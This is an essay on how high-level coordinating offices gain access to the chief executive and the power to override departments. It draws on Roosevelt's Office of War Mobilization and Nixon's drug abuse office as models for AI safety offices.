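# AI safety offices that report to the top: cases and design choices

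## What direct access and override power are, and how an office gets them

Some governments and companies keep a small office close to the person at the top that can stop or change what the departments do. The United States coordinated its war production through such an office in the 1940s, and since 2023 several governments and AI companies have borrowed from the idea in creating offices for the risks of artificial intelligence. The strength of such an office depends mostly on whether its head can reach the person at the top and whether the departments have to obey it, and many offices have had only one of the two.

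The usual reason for creating such an office is a danger that no single department is responsible for. Suppose an engineer in a country's water ministry finds that the foundation of a large dam is leaking. The safe course is to lower the water at once. But the energy ministry runs the turbines and has a winter electricity target to meet, the agriculture ministry has promised farmers a full reservoir by spring, and the finance ministry wants no new spending this year. The engineer can write a memo to her director, who can take it to the minister, who can raise it with the other three ministers. The reservoir stays full because each of those three has a respectable reason to leave the water where it is, even though all four ministers are doing their jobs.

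*Presidential use of White House "Czars"*, James Pfiffner's 2009 testimony to a US Senate committee, described the same pattern in Washington. Departments understandably see national policy from their own perspectives and clash over it, so somebody below the president has to narrow the options before they reach him.

### Access and the three forms of override

"Chief executive" here means the person who heads the organisation, whether a president, prime minister, agency head or company CEO. Direct access is the right or practice of bringing a matter to the chief executive without another official's permission. The engineer would have direct access if she could take her findings to the prime minister without asking her own minister first.

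High rank does not guarantee direct access. Harold Relyea (2009), in *Presidential Advice and Senate Consent*, retells a story about Luther Hodges, President Kennedy's secretary of commerce, who was apparently unhappy that he saw so little of the president. In June 1961 Hodges put a "candid discussion" of relations with the White House staff on the Cabinet's agenda, but Kennedy ignored the item. An office with a formal right to see the chief executive can also run into a gatekeeper, an aide who controls whether it actually does. In the White House this is usually the chief of staff, whose job, as Pfiffner described it, includes keeping a large staff of coordinators in order.

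Override power is authority to change, stop or replace a decision of another department. It comes in three forms:

- Directive power is authority to order another department to act: a dam safety office tells the energy ministry to lower the reservoir by five metres, and the ministry must do it.
- Clearance power is authority to hold an action until the office has approved it: the energy ministry may not refill the reservoir before the office has signed off the repaired foundation.
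- Budget review is authority to examine, certify or alter other departments' spending plans: the office sends back the water ministry's budget because it leaves out the repairs.

Orders, clearance and budget review make different demands on the office. To give a useful order, the office has to know what the department should do instead, and then check whether the department did it. Clearance is easier to operate because work can't proceed until the office signs, though a department can try to describe its project as something that needs no signature. Budget review is slow. It can cut a bad programme's funding next year, but it does little about an immediate danger, such as a reservoir that is already full.

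### Having one without the other

An office with access but no override power can warn the chief executive but must wait for him to act. Pfiffner compared White House aides to staff officers in an army, who advise while line officers command. Such an aide may have direct access to the president, but he doesn't control the departments' appointments or budgets and cannot enforce a decision on them. He can ask the president to back him, but a president has time for only so many of these appeals. Franklin Roosevelt deliberately limited his assistants in this way. His 1939 order gave them "no authority over anyone in any department or agency", as the Congressional Research Service's *The Debate Over Selected Presidential Assistants and Advisors* (2014) recounts. The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced in October 2026 to coordinate federal work on AI, began in a similar position.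 It reports to him and his chief of staff, according to the announcement reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), but The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* pointed out that he had not stated its powers.

Override power without access fails after the order is given, because an opponent who has access can get it reversed. Suppose the law lets a dam inspector order the water lowered, but she reports to a deputy minister. The energy minister complains to the prime minister, who hears only one side and cancels the order that afternoon. Something close to this happened to the National Emergency Council, which Roosevelt reorganised in 1934 to coordinate his relief programmes. According to Relyea, Roosevelt expanded the executive director's authority enough to make him a strong presidential agent, but never treated the holders of the post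 as one. The council last met in April 1936.

An office with both direct access and override power can settle most disputes itself and defend its decisions when a department appeals. James Byrnes, who ran Roosevelt's Office of War Mobilization from 1943, could issue directives that agencies had a duty to carry out, and he worked from the East Wing of the White House. Relyea attributed the wartime coordinators' success to presidential support so firm that people regarded their orders as the president's own. In such cases, access and power reinforce each other. An official who can block an action on his own authority seldom needs the president's time, and a department head hesitates to appeal a decision by someone the president plainly trusts.

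An office with neither direct access nor override power is in the same position as the engineer at the start. It can still do some good by publishing what it finds, or by persuading someone who has access or power, but it depends on other people's willingness to listen.

### Orders, statutes and the leader's word

An American office of this kind can be based on an executive order, a statute, or only the president's backing. An executive order is a president's written directive to the government. Kevin Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a legal introduction for Congress, explains that the Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute grants a general power to issue them, though everyone accepts that presidents have it. An order has legal effect only when it draws on a power the president already has from the Constitution or an act of Congress.

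The White House budget office normally circulates a draft to the agencies with an interest in it, and three rounds of comments are common. The departments that a new office is supposed to overrule therefore get several chances to weaken its powers before the president signs. He can skip this procedure, and Richards notes that doing so has no legal consequence.

An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves, until a court strikes it down or someone revokes it. Revoking it is easy, since the next president needs only to sign a new order. Richards gives the example of an order that George H. W. Bush signed in April 1992, which required contractors under most federal contracts to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in February 1993, George W. Bush restored the requirement in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again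 in 2009. A new president could similarly abolish an office that rests on an order alone.

A statute lasts longer because only a later statute can repeal it. Congress asks for something in return. When it put Byrnes's office on a statutory footing in 1944, it required the Senate to confirm the director and gave him a two-year term. The president thus gives up some freedom to choose and direct the official, and the official gains a post that the next president cannot abolish with a signature. (How freely a president may dismiss such an official is a separate matter.)

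Informal backing is the quickest to obtain. Ridge (2009) recalled in *Testimony of the Honorable Thomas J. Ridge* that there was no job description when George W. Bush telephoned him, then governor of Pennsylvania, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and asked him to take on homeland security. The order that defined his office came on 8 October, the day he was sworn in. Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser during the war, drew his great influence from friendship and from his record of getting things done. Such an arrangement can end without anyone revoking it, because the president loses interest or leaves office.

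Congress retains some control over all three through funding. In the appropriations acts for 2012 and 2014, it barred spending on a few posts, including the White House directors for health reform and urban affairs. The Obama administration objected that presidents have the prerogative to choose whom they take advice from. Appropriations can also help an office, because the Supreme Court has treated those that acknowledge an executive order as Congress's approval of the order after the fact.

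### Why an order reaches agencies more easily than companies

The Constitution vests executive power in the president and requires him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Agency officials help him do this, so he can usually direct them by order, within the limits Congress has set. When a law assigns a decision to a particular agency, it is less clear how far a White House office may take over that decision. Critics objected on this ground to Ronald Reagan's 1981 order on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations, and no court ever ruled on the question.

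A private company does not work for the president, and the leading case on his power to take one over is *Youngstown* (1952). During the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep them running through a threatened strike. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress authorised it. In a concurring opinion that courts still use, Justice Robert Jackson sorted presidential action by what Congress has done. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act. When Congress has been silent, he is in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends heavily on circumstances. His power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had provided other methods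 of seizure that Truman had not used.

The Defense Production Act is an example of the authorised kind. In it, Congress lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and require companies to put defence contracts first. In April 2020 Trump invoked it to keep meat and poultry plants open during the pandemic, and delegated the power to his agriculture secretary.

The government can also reach companies indirectly, through the terms on which it buys from them, as with the union notice, but this approach has limits. In 1996 a federal appeals court struck down an order that barred federal contracts with employers who permanently replaced lawful strikers.

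A president could probably order the agencies under him to stop using a model until an AI safety office had cleared it, but he would generally need a statute authorizing him to stop the company from releasing that model to everyone else.

### What scholars mean by a "czar"

Journalists call many of these officials czars, but the word has no settled meaning. The Congressional Research Service traces it back at least to Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, when a 1942 newspaper cartoon showed his czars of prices, production and ships. Reporters have since used it for White House advisers, special envoys and Senate-confirmed officials.

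Scholars have tried to narrow the term "czar", but their definitions hardly overlap. Pfiffner's czar is a member of the White House staff who coordinates a policy across departments, without Senate confirmation or legal authority to decide anything. Mitchel Sollenberger and Mark Rozell, in their book *The President's Czars*, reserve the word for officials who do decide. According to *All the President's Czars*, a review of the book in Law & Liberty, their czar lacks Senate confirmation for the role and has final authority over policies, budgets or rules. They would call an adviser who has only access to the president a "media-named" czar, while Pfiffner would count that adviser as a real one. Pfiffner's definition therefore describes access and theirs describes override power, and some of the quarrel over whether czars are harmless comes from people talking about different officials.

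Sollenberger and Rozell hold that czars violate the separation of powers and should be abolished. Most of the experts consulted for Government Executive's *Experts say policy 'czars' fall within presidential authority* (2009) saw no abuse, provided that the czars did not try to give orders to agency heads or issue regulations. Those actions are exactly what Sollenberger and Rozell are worried about. The reviewer of their book asks whether the president is at fault if Congress has gone along with czars for decades, or whether the fault lies in a constitution that gives members of Congress little reason to defend it as an institution.

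Accountability to Congress is also a problem. When a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on czars in October 2009, the Obama administration sent no witnesses. Instead, according to the Wilson Center's *Policy Czars Fuel White House Power Surge*, it sent a three-page letter denying that there was any legitimate concern. Ridge, on his president's instructions, at first declined to testify and offered private briefings, and Senator Robert Byrd would wave a pocket copy of the Constitution at him. This secrecy does not seem necessary, since Relyea found that the wartime production chiefs, who held far more power, appeared repeatedly before the Senate committee investigating the defence programme.

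It is harder to say whether czars work. Luther Gulick, an administrator who watched the wartime czars closely, thought they generally got results but caused a great deal of confusion for other programmes. Vaughn and Villalobos judged the results under Obama mixed, and in *The Policy Czar Debate* (2012) they concluded that the political and organisational costs had outweighed the benefits. Presidents may still have good reasons to appoint czars, even ones who achieve little. The pair's later *Czars in the White House* (2015), a set of case studies from the energy czar of the 1970s to Obama's staff, explains that presidents keep appointing them to get around partisan polarisation and manage the complexity of the federal government.

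### Comparing one office with another

Ridge told the senators what he would ask about any such post: who reports to whom, how specific the job description is, whether the holder initiates, coordinates or executes policy, and whether he is accountable to the same person he reports to. To compare offices as unlike as a wartime agency and a bank's risk department, it helps to add some history:

1. Who created the office, and by what instrument?
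2. What could it do to another department?
3. Which dispute did it win or lose?
4. How did it end, if it has ended?
5. How far can its design take the credit or the blame?

The dispute matters because an office's powers on paper can be misleading, and people find out how well those powers work when the office clashes with a strong department.

The last question is the hardest, because an office may do well because of its powers, because a gifted person ran it, or because a war made everyone unusually willing to cooperate. Comparing cases that share some of these factors but not others helps separate their effects. In January 1942 Roosevelt gave Donald Nelson, the chairman of the War Production Board, authority over nearly the whole domestic war effort, and Nelson let others take over much of it. Byrnes, under the same president and in the same war, kept his authority. The wording of their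 orders probably explains only part of that difference.

The following sections compare offices chosen for their contrasts in powers, access and outcomes, not as a representative sample. Most are well documented because they became famous or because something went badly wrong. An office that quietly prevented accidents, or did nothing for ten years, leaves much less to study. The number of successes among these offices therefore does not show how likely a new office is to succeed.

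## The Office of War Mobilization, 1943–1946

The United States tried several ways of coordinating war production before Roosevelt settled on James Byrnes's office in May 1943. *Executive Order 8629* created the Office of Production Management in January 1941, with four members: a director general, an associate director general, and the secretaries of war and the navy. That August, Roosevelt set a board of agency heads above it. According to *Coordinating the War Agencies*, a chapter of official history, the theory was that putting the responsible officials on the same board would lead them to a single policy. After Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt put one man in charge of war production.

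### The War Production Board

Roosevelt chose Donald Nelson, the chief merchandising executive of the retailer Sears, to chair the War Production Board, which he established on 16 January 1942. Nelson could decide how federal departments handled war procurement and production, and the board's other members could only advise him. He could also requisition property and compel any company to accept a war order. His staff grew to about 20,000 people.

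Within three months Nelson had given away much of this power. In March and April 1942 he issued orders that let the Army and the Navy buy their own weapons. The War Department still had to follow the board's policies, but Gropman writes in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* that the department treated the order as a surrender and used its rights to the limit. That summer a joint Army and Navy board almost won a rule requiring Nelson to get its agreement for his main decisions.

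A Senate committee under Harry Truman complained a year later that Nelson could have taken over all military procurement. Nelson answered that many of his staff came from weapons manufacturers and would have been buying from their old employers, and that training civilians for the work would have taken too long. Gropman doubts that the services would have given way without a damaging fight. Herman Somers, whose *Presidential Agency* (1950) is the main study of Byrnes's office, blamed Nelson for not using all the power he had and Roosevelt for diluting it.

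Even a tougher chairman than Nelson would have had trouble dividing metal between bombers and tanks, because that in effect meant deciding what kind of war to fight. That decision belonged to the president and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. Nelson's experts usually did not know the strategic plans. They could point out that the Army had ordered more bombs than its bombers could carry, but they struggled to challenge a project that the Army called a military necessity. In 1942 the War Department began the Canol project, which included oil wells in northern Canada, a pipeline and a refinery, without considering cheaper ways to supply the region. Civilians in Washington were poorly placed to argue that a Japanese advance through Alaska was too unlikely to justify the cost.

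### The feasibility dispute of 1942

The board did win one large argument with the services, over whether the economy could produce what they had ordered. Nelson had a small Planning Committee under the economist Robert Nathan, with Simon Kuznets, later a Nobel laureate, leading its research. According to the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946), the committee first estimated in February 1942 that the country could produce about $40 billion of munitions and war construction that year, while the schedules already came to $47 billion. Nelson decided to aim for the higher figure anyway.

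By October the gap had widened. The board put capacity for 1943 at about $75 billion, against stated military requirements of about $92 billion. Adding the expected shortfall in 1942 deliveries to the services raised the requirements to $97 billion. Kuznets calculated that aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies would take about $49 billion if left uncut. That left $26 billion of capacity for everything else, for which the services wanted $48 billion, so the remaining programmes would have to shrink by nearly half.

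Orders on this scale do harm even if everyone expects to miss the target. Companies build factories that there will never be enough metal to supply, and the construction uses steel and labour that existing factories need. The board's statistics director was already forecasting shortages of 26 per cent for copper and 14 per cent for aluminium.

Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply services, called the data unreliable. According to the Hoover Institution's review of Jim Lacey's *Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, he trusted the president, Nelson and officers who knew something about production more than a board of "economists and statisticians", and he recommended hiding the report from thoughtful men.

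On 13 October the War Production Board resolved that the programme was impossible. Its chairman, Nelson, had authority to direct war production, but instead of ordering a cut he asked the Joint Chiefs to review their own requirements. On 26 November they sent back a programme of $80.1 billion, down from $92.9 billion. They had cut $3.9 billion from the ground army, $3.7 billion from aircraft and $3 billion from the Navy. Kuznets welcomed the reduction but pointed out that the services had cut least where production was hardest, and the new total was still $5 billion above the board's estimate of capacity.

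The board therefore won by showing the services that their plans could not work, and the services themselves decided what to give up. Its economists soon left. Their Planning Committee last met on 1 April 1943, and the members resigned shortly afterwards.

### Byrnes and Executive Order 9347

By then Nelson was also in conflict with other civilian officials. Roosevelt had appointed separate chiefs for food, petroleum and rubber, and each wanted more materials than Nelson could spare. Time's *business struggle for power* reported that the rubber chief got 43.6 per cent of what he wanted after a bitter dispute. *Coordinating the War Agencies* describes Nelson as the much-abused referee of a free-for-all, in which agency heads brought in friendly congressmen and sometimes a note the president had initialled.

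More and more of these quarrels went to Byrnes, a former senator and Supreme Court justice who was a close friend of Roosevelt. Since October 1942 he had been director of economic stabilization, responsible for holding down prices. He worked in the White House with a handful of assistants. His orders were to develop a comprehensive economic policy, but in practice he settled disputes between agencies, and soon these included disputes that had little to do with prices. Truman was threatening to create a war mobilization board by law if Roosevelt did not act.

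Byrnes drafted the order for the new office himself, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Office of War Mobilization (and Reconversion)* (1996). On 27 May 1943 Roosevelt, in *Executive Order 9347*, gave the office three functions:

- to develop programmes for using the nation's resources and manpower;
- to settle controversies between the agencies that produced, bought or moved supplies;
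- to issue directives to those agencies "on policy or operations".

The agencies had to carry out the directives and report on their progress, all subject to the president's direction and control. Byrnes could thus issue directives, but he had no general clearance power or budget review. The order covered only federal agencies, so he had to reach companies through bodies such as Nelson's board.

Byrnes began with a staff of ten and had only 16 people by November 1944. He ran no programmes and took his information from the agencies' own staffs. The order gave him a committee of senior officials to consult, but the committee proved ineffective. His office instead called in whichever agencies had a stake in the question. He usually waited until two agencies disagreed, listened to both, and decided.

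This method kept the office small and gave the agencies little reason to suspect that Byrnes wanted to take over their work. But it also meant that he often came to problems late, and a Senate subcommittee had already criticised his stabilization office for curing problems instead of preventing them. He sometimes acted more broadly. In 1943 Nelson's board and the War Manpower Commission disagreed over whether the board could tell the commission which industries should get workers first. In September Byrnes's office issued a directive that set up a procedure for assigning workers in crowded parts of the West Coast, and the government later extended the procedure to other areas.

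### The Navy appeals to Roosevelt

The clearest test of the office began soon after Byrnes took charge, when he wrote to the head of every agency that bought war supplies. He set out his powers and told each head to create a board, including one member from his office, to review the agency's purchases. Lend-Lease, which supplied the allies, and the Maritime Commission complied at once.

Byrnes had to tell the Army twice to set up a board to review its procurement orders. The board needed military information to judge whether the orders were excessive, but the Army refused to show any to civilians. The Army gave in after Byrnes told the chief of staff that he would take the refusal to the president.

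The Navy resisted Byrnes's orders for months. Counting on its special relationship with Roosevelt, a former assistant secretary of the navy, it bypassed Byrnes and sent memoranda directly to the president. Byrnes also wrote to Roosevelt, claiming that the Army's cooperation had saved billions of dollars and complaining that the Navy would not cooperate. The savings figure was his own, and he had a strong incentive to exaggerate it. Roosevelt forwarded the Navy's memoranda to Byrnes to answer and insisted that the Navy follow Byrnes's orders, which it finally did.

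Roosevelt forwarded the memoranda to Byrnes, and the departments learned that any appeal to the president would be sent back to Byrnes. Even the War Department came to treat his decisions as final on most matters. He had more trouble with the Joint Chiefs, but he got a representative of his office onto a new production committee in their organisation. Nelson's board had never had a seat on any of the Joint Chiefs' committees, which was one reason its experts knew so little about strategy.

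Byrnes's closeness to the president was less welcome to officials who disagreed with him or were left out. Roosevelt had assured Chester Davis, the food administrator, that Davis would report directly to him. Davis ended up reporting to the director of economic stabilization instead, and he learned from the radio that the government would subsidise food prices. In June 1943 he protested that he had responsibility for food while others made the decisions, and asked to see Roosevelt. Byrnes, who also opposed the general subsidy programme, discussed the situation with the president, and Roosevelt accepted Davis's resignation without meeting him. Byrnes could settle disputes because officials had difficulty getting past him, but this also gave him control over who reached the president.

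### The office under the 1944 act

The main dispute in 1944 was over reconversion, the return of factories to civilian goods. Nelson wanted to begin during the war and lost his job over the issue. The military objected, and the War Manpower Commission sided with it because workers were scarce. Byrnes's office allowed limited reconversion in August 1944, slowed it sharply in December during the Battle of the Bulge, and let it resume in March 1945. From early 1944, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies, no agency made a policy decision on reconversion without clearing it with the office. The 1943 order did not mention this clearance power, which grew out of Byrnes's power to issue directives.

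According to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*, the War Mobilization and Reconversion Act of 3 October 1944 replaced Byrnes's office with an independent agency, the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion. On the same day, Roosevelt's *Executive Order 9488* (1944) transferred the old office's staff, records and money to the new one. Congress now required regular reports, in addition to the Senate confirmation and fixed term already described. The agency's third quarterly report, *The Road to Tokyo and Beyond* (1945), was addressed to the president and both houses.

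Byrnes left in 1945, and his friend Fred Vinson, who had followed him as stabilization director, was sworn in as his successor in the East Wing, as Time reported. The staff rose to 80 by June 1945 and 146 by May 1946, because reconversion required far more planning than refereeing disputes had. The office also absorbed what remained of economic stabilization, under the order reproduced in the Truman Library's *Transferring the Functions of the Office of Economic Stabilization*. It lost its place at the top in December 1946, when Truman merged it into another agency, the Office of Temporary Controls. The National Archives list its last head as a commissioner within that agency. The 1944 act did not prevent Truman from doing this by executive order, because Congress had given presidents the power in wartime to rearrange agencies.

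### Design, standing and the war

A shared wish to win the war probably made it easier for the losers of a dispute to accept the result. But Byrnes and Nelson both had that advantage, so it cannot explain why Byrnes kept his authority and Nelson lost his. Byrnes also had better timing, because by the time he was settling disputes, the government knew much more accurately what it had to divide. In the second quarter of 1943, Nelson's board had begun using the Controlled Materials Plan, which divided the available steel, copper and aluminium among the agencies every three months.

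The design of Byrnes's office also helped. Byrnes had no programme of his own to defend, whereas Nelson both allocated materials and heard the complaints about the allocations, so every agency that lost had a grievance against Nelson. During reconversion, agencies kept clearing their decisions with the office after Byrnes had left and Roosevelt had died, which is some evidence that the office's advantage did not depend entirely on Byrnes. By then, though, the office also had statutory authority, so it is hard to credit the original design alone.

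Byrnes's standing with Roosevelt probably mattered most. Nelson's order was broad enough to let him fight the services, but he lacked the president's firm support. In January 1942, while still on the Supreme Court, Byrnes had warned Roosevelt that Nelson would last only as long as he visibly had the president's complete confidence. *The Executive Office as Administrative Coordinator* similarly finds that coordination in the presidency generally depends much more on the personal skills of the president and his closest associates than on a formal hierarchy.

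The design made it easy for Roosevelt to support Byrnes. To back him against the Navy, Roosevelt only had to forward a few memoranda and instruct the Navy to obey. He told a friend that since appointing Byrnes he had time "to sit down and think" for the first time in the war.

Charles E. Wilson, who had been Nelson's production chief, ran the Office of Defense Mobilization during the Korean War with powers much like those Byrnes had held, but without the same support. In the steel dispute that led to the *Youngstown* case, Wilson thought the companies should be allowed to raise prices to cover higher wages. Truman did not back him, and Wilson resigned in 1952.

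## Nixon's drug abuse office and later White House coordinators

Congress let the director of Richard Nixon's Special Action Office for Drug Abuse Prevention change other departments' budget requests, a power that Byrnes lacked in 1943. The first director, Jerome Jaffe, also began with the president's personal support, but he had lost most of his influence by the time he left in 1973. The office closed two years later.

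### How the office began

Nixon campaigned on crime in 1968, and once in office he told Egil Krogh, a young lawyer on his domestic staff, to reduce it in Washington, D.C. In Frontline's interview *Egil 'Bud' Krogh, Jr*, Krogh recalled with some embarrassment that he had telephoned the mayor and asked him to call back when the crime had stopped. Over the next six or seven months, the city's count of serious crimes rose from about 169 a day to 202.

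A better idea came from Robert DuPont, a psychiatrist in the city's corrections department. In the summer of 1969 he tested people as they entered the city's jail and identified 44 per cent of them as heroin addicts. He began treating addicts with methadone, a synthetic opioid that patients swallow once a day. It holds off the craving for heroin and, at a steady dose, produces no high. Krogh said that crimes linked to addiction fell appreciably within three or four months, and the White House began to plan a national programme.

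The federal government's drug programmes were badly organised. Fourteen agencies ran them with no agreed aim, and they disagreed about methadone. Bertram Brown, the director of the National Institute of Mental Health, objected to the government giving addicts another opiate. According to Krogh, Brown had persuaded his superior, Elliot Richardson, the secretary of health, education and welfare, to agree.

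In the Nixon Foundation's *No Final Victories* (2018), the transcript of a panel of former officials, Jeffrey Donfeld, who worked for Krogh, described how the White House overruled Richardson and Brown. John Ehrlichman, Nixon's domestic policy chief, called a meeting with the two men, the attorney general and the head of the federal narcotics bureau. Only Donfeld argued for methadone. The others opposed him or kept quiet, but his recommendation was the one that went to Nixon. The panel was friendly and the story flatters Donfeld, but Krogh's account also has Brown and Richardson on the losing side.

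Donfeld had visited treatment programmes around the country and found that Jaffe, a psychiatrist who ran the Illinois programme, was the only person nobody criticised. According to the Nixon Library, Jaffe met Nixon and his aides in the Oval Office for more than an hour on 10 June 1971. A week later Nixon announced the new office, with Jaffe in charge.

### What the director could do

*Executive Order 11599* (Nixon, 1971) created the office and made its director, Jaffe, the president's special representative for all federal drug programmes except law enforcement. Jaffe could set policies and standards, and the agencies had to comply with them "to the maximum extent permitted by law". On money, he could only make recommendations to the White House budget office.

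Congress gave the office a statute in March 1972, without a single dissenting vote. DuPont, who succeeded Jaffe as director, later listed its main powers in a memorandum that survives among the White House (1975) papers on the office's future. The director could:

- review any department's plans and budget requests for drug prevention and treatment, and modify them where necessary;
- give departments money from the office's own appropriations;
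- ask the president to order a department to follow the office's guidelines, if the director found that its work was suffering.

The power to change budget requests was a strong form of budget review. The director also had the right to ask for a presidential order, but how useful that was depended entirely on the director's standing with the president.

The act also contained a sunset clause, which would close the office on 30 June 1975 unless Congress renewed it. Donfeld said that he and his colleagues wanted the clause because an office that had not done its job in three or four years ought to disappear. They intended the office to bring the treatment programmes together quickly and then hand them to a new National Institute on Drug Abuse inside Richardson's department.

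### Why law enforcement stayed out

The first White House plan also gave the office authority over the drug police. The Justice Department and its narcotics bureau argued against this, according to Hogan's briefing for Congress, *Coordination of Federal Efforts to Control Illicit Drug Traffic* (1983). They claimed that nobody had enough standing with both police officers and doctors to direct the two, and that treatment needed central direction more than policing did at the time.

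The second argument was plausible because fourteen agencies were quarrelling, but both arguments came from organisations that the office would otherwise have supervised. Many in Congress wanted the office to cover law enforcement, and the act itself declared that the country needed a strategy covering both the drug trade and the treatment of addicts. Congress still gave way to the administration and left law enforcement out of the office's remit.

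By 1972 the White House therefore had three drug offices. Jaffe's handled treatment and prevention, Myles Ambrose's prosecuted street dealers, and Krogh ran a cabinet committee on the foreign supply of heroin. The worst rivalry was between the narcotics bureau and the Customs Service. Agents of the two services once drew guns on each other at a border crossing because one wanted to follow a smuggler and the other wanted to arrest him. Krogh had to mediate, and told them that the president had declared war on drugs but "shooting each other isn't part of it". Jaffe had no say in this rivalry.

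The narrower job may have spared Jaffe some fights. In his Frontline interview, *Dr. Jerome Jaffe*, he recalled that he and the law enforcement side agreed, because a higher price for heroin would push more addicts into treatment.

### Testing the soldiers who left Vietnam

Jaffe's best-known success came in his first weeks. Two congressmen had returned from Vietnam and claimed that 10 to 15 per cent of American soldiers there were heroin addicts. The Pentagon put the number at about a hundred men, but it had counted only those it had convicted and imprisoned for using heroin. Krogh went to Vietnam to see for himself. At one base, a soldier told him where to buy heroin, even after hearing that Krogh came from the White House.

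When Krogh reported back, Nixon invited the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff to breakfast. He asked Laird how many addicts there were in the military, and Laird said a hundred. Nixon then told him to listen to Krogh's briefing.

Jaffe wanted to test every soldier's urine before he boarded the plane home. Anyone who tested positive for heroin would stay behind for about two weeks of treatment, according to the Nixon Foundation. Donfeld recalled that generals and admirals told Jaffe that no machine could test samples fast enough. Jaffe called scientists in California who had built two machines that took 30 seconds per sample, and the Air Force flew both machines to Vietnam.

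The plan also required changing military law, because heroin use was a court-martial offence and no soldier would cooperate with a test that could put him in prison. Jaffe recalled that the president simply ordered the change. The military built the treatment centres and collection points, and about two and a half weeks after the start it was testing the roughly 1,000 men who left each day.

All of this happened before Congress passed the 1972 act, so it did not depend on the act's powers. Jaffe had no authority of his own over military justice or aircraft, but he got what he needed on both because Nixon had made clear at breakfast that he backed Jaffe.

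### What the follow-up study found

Donfeld cited one batch of 22,000 tests in which 4.5 per cent of the samples were positive. He and Krogh both concluded that the congressmen had exaggerated. But the test results and the congressmen's figure measured different things. A soldier could pass by not using heroin for about three days, and news of the tests spread quickly, so the positive results counted only the men who could not or would not stop, or who had not heard about the tests.

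The office commissioned the sociologist Lee Robins to do a follow-up study of Army enlisted men who had left Vietnam in September 1971. According to DuPont's summary in the White House papers, 43 per cent of the men admitted using narcotics in Vietnam and 20 per cent had been addicted. By that count, the congressmen had, if anything, understated the problem. Only 2 per cent of the men were still using narcotics in 1972. Jaffe put the relapse rate among those who had been addicted at 5 per cent in the first year home and at most 10 to 15 per cent over three years, which he said was the opposite of what everybody had expected.

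The study showed that most soldiers who became addicted in Vietnam did not remain addicted at home. It could not show how much of this was due to Jaffe's programme, because every man in the sample had faced the test and there was no similar untested group. A fairer comparison would have needed men who left that spring, before the tests began. Going home also took the men away from the war, the friends they had used heroin with, and a cheap and plentiful supply. DuPont credited a combination of testing, treatment, the return to the United States and poorer heroin.

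The difference between 20 per cent addicted and 4.5 per cent testing positive fits Jaffe's claim that the tests made soldiers stop using heroin. But some of the addicted men might have quit earlier in their tour, and the two figures may not describe the same soldiers.

The office's record at home has a similar difficulty. DuPont wrote that federally supported treatment grew from 16,000 places to 128,000 and that waiting lists in several large cities fell to zero. Money must explain much of that, since the office's figures show federal spending on prevention and treatment rising from $135 million in the 1971 budget year to $363 million in 1972, more than twice the amount for drug law enforcement. The office probably added direction. It reduced the number of agencies involved from 14 to 9 and helped push methadone through a department whose experts opposed it. A former official of that department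 remembered Richardson telling his staff that he expected them to jump when the White House called.

### How Jaffe lost his access

Jaffe reached the president mostly through Krogh. Peter Bourne, later Jimmy Carter's drug adviser, described Krogh to PBS as the office's contact in the White House. Even a friendly aide in this position controls the office's access to the president, because he can stop providing it.

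G. Larry Mays, a political scientist, examined the office in 1981, and Hogan's briefing summarises what he found. Mays thought that the office had some early successes but did not meet its original expectations, because influential presidential aides lost confidence in Jaffe. He described the decline in stages:

1. Krogh, a trusted aide, could guarantee that Jaffe saw Nixon.
2. The question arose of replacing Brown, the opponent of methadone, as head of the National Institute of Mental Health, and Jaffe wavered.
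3. Krogh stopped being Jaffe's contact. Mays thought this ended Jaffe's effective contact with the president, and his influence declined with it.
4. Under DuPont the office moved out of the president's Executive Office to Rockville, Maryland, about 15 miles from the White House.

The participants' accounts support only part of this. Krogh confirmed that Brown resisted the methadone programme, but he called him "a very fine man" and did not mention any attempt to remove him. Jaffe recalled being free to recruit his staff as he chose and did not describe losing access. He said he had suspected almost from the first day that the government's interest in treatment would not last. Both men gave these interviews in 2000, nearly 30 years later, and Frontline edited them, so what they left out is weak evidence against Mays.

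A simpler explanation for the change of contact is that Krogh had other work. Besides drugs, he handled crime, housing, transportation and government reorganisation, according to the Online Archive of California. In the summer of 1971, just after he and Jaffe reported to Nixon on Vietnam, Ehrlichman assigned him to investigate the leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the war. The investigation took up much of the next five or six weeks and later led to his spending four months in prison, because the unit he supervised had committed a burglary. By December 1972, he was waiting for the Senate to confirm him as under secretary of transportation, according to the National Archives' *Exit Interview With Egil M. Krogh* (1972).

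Jaffe would therefore have lost Krogh by early 1973 whatever he did about Brown. Hogan's summary of Mays does not date the quarrel, so it is hard to tell whether Krogh dropped Jaffe or simply left. I would not put much weight on the Brown affair alone. Jaffe's access depended on one overworked aide, and the statute gave him no other means of access.

The move to Rockville is also less clear than Mays made it sound. In January 1975 the office still had 20 people in the New Executive Office Building, close to the White House. By then DuPont ran both the Special Action Office and the National Institute on Drug Abuse. Perhaps most of the work moved to the institute while a small staff stayed in Washington. That would still have left the director with a large agency to run and less time to coordinate other agencies.

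A veteran enforcement official told Hogan privately that the country had already had a drug czar in Krogh, "the only kind that works". Krogh had no statutory authority or power to review budgets, but he dealt with treatment, police and foreign supply together and could meet with Nixon.

### The office in decline

In 1973 the National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse, which Congress had created and Nixon had partly appointed, credited the Special Action Office with progress towards a unified policy. But it found that "fragmentation of authority" still threatened to defeat the effort, even in treatment and prevention, where the office was supposed to be in charge. It also complained of a "drug abuse industrial complex" of agencies that turned short-term programmes into permanent ones.

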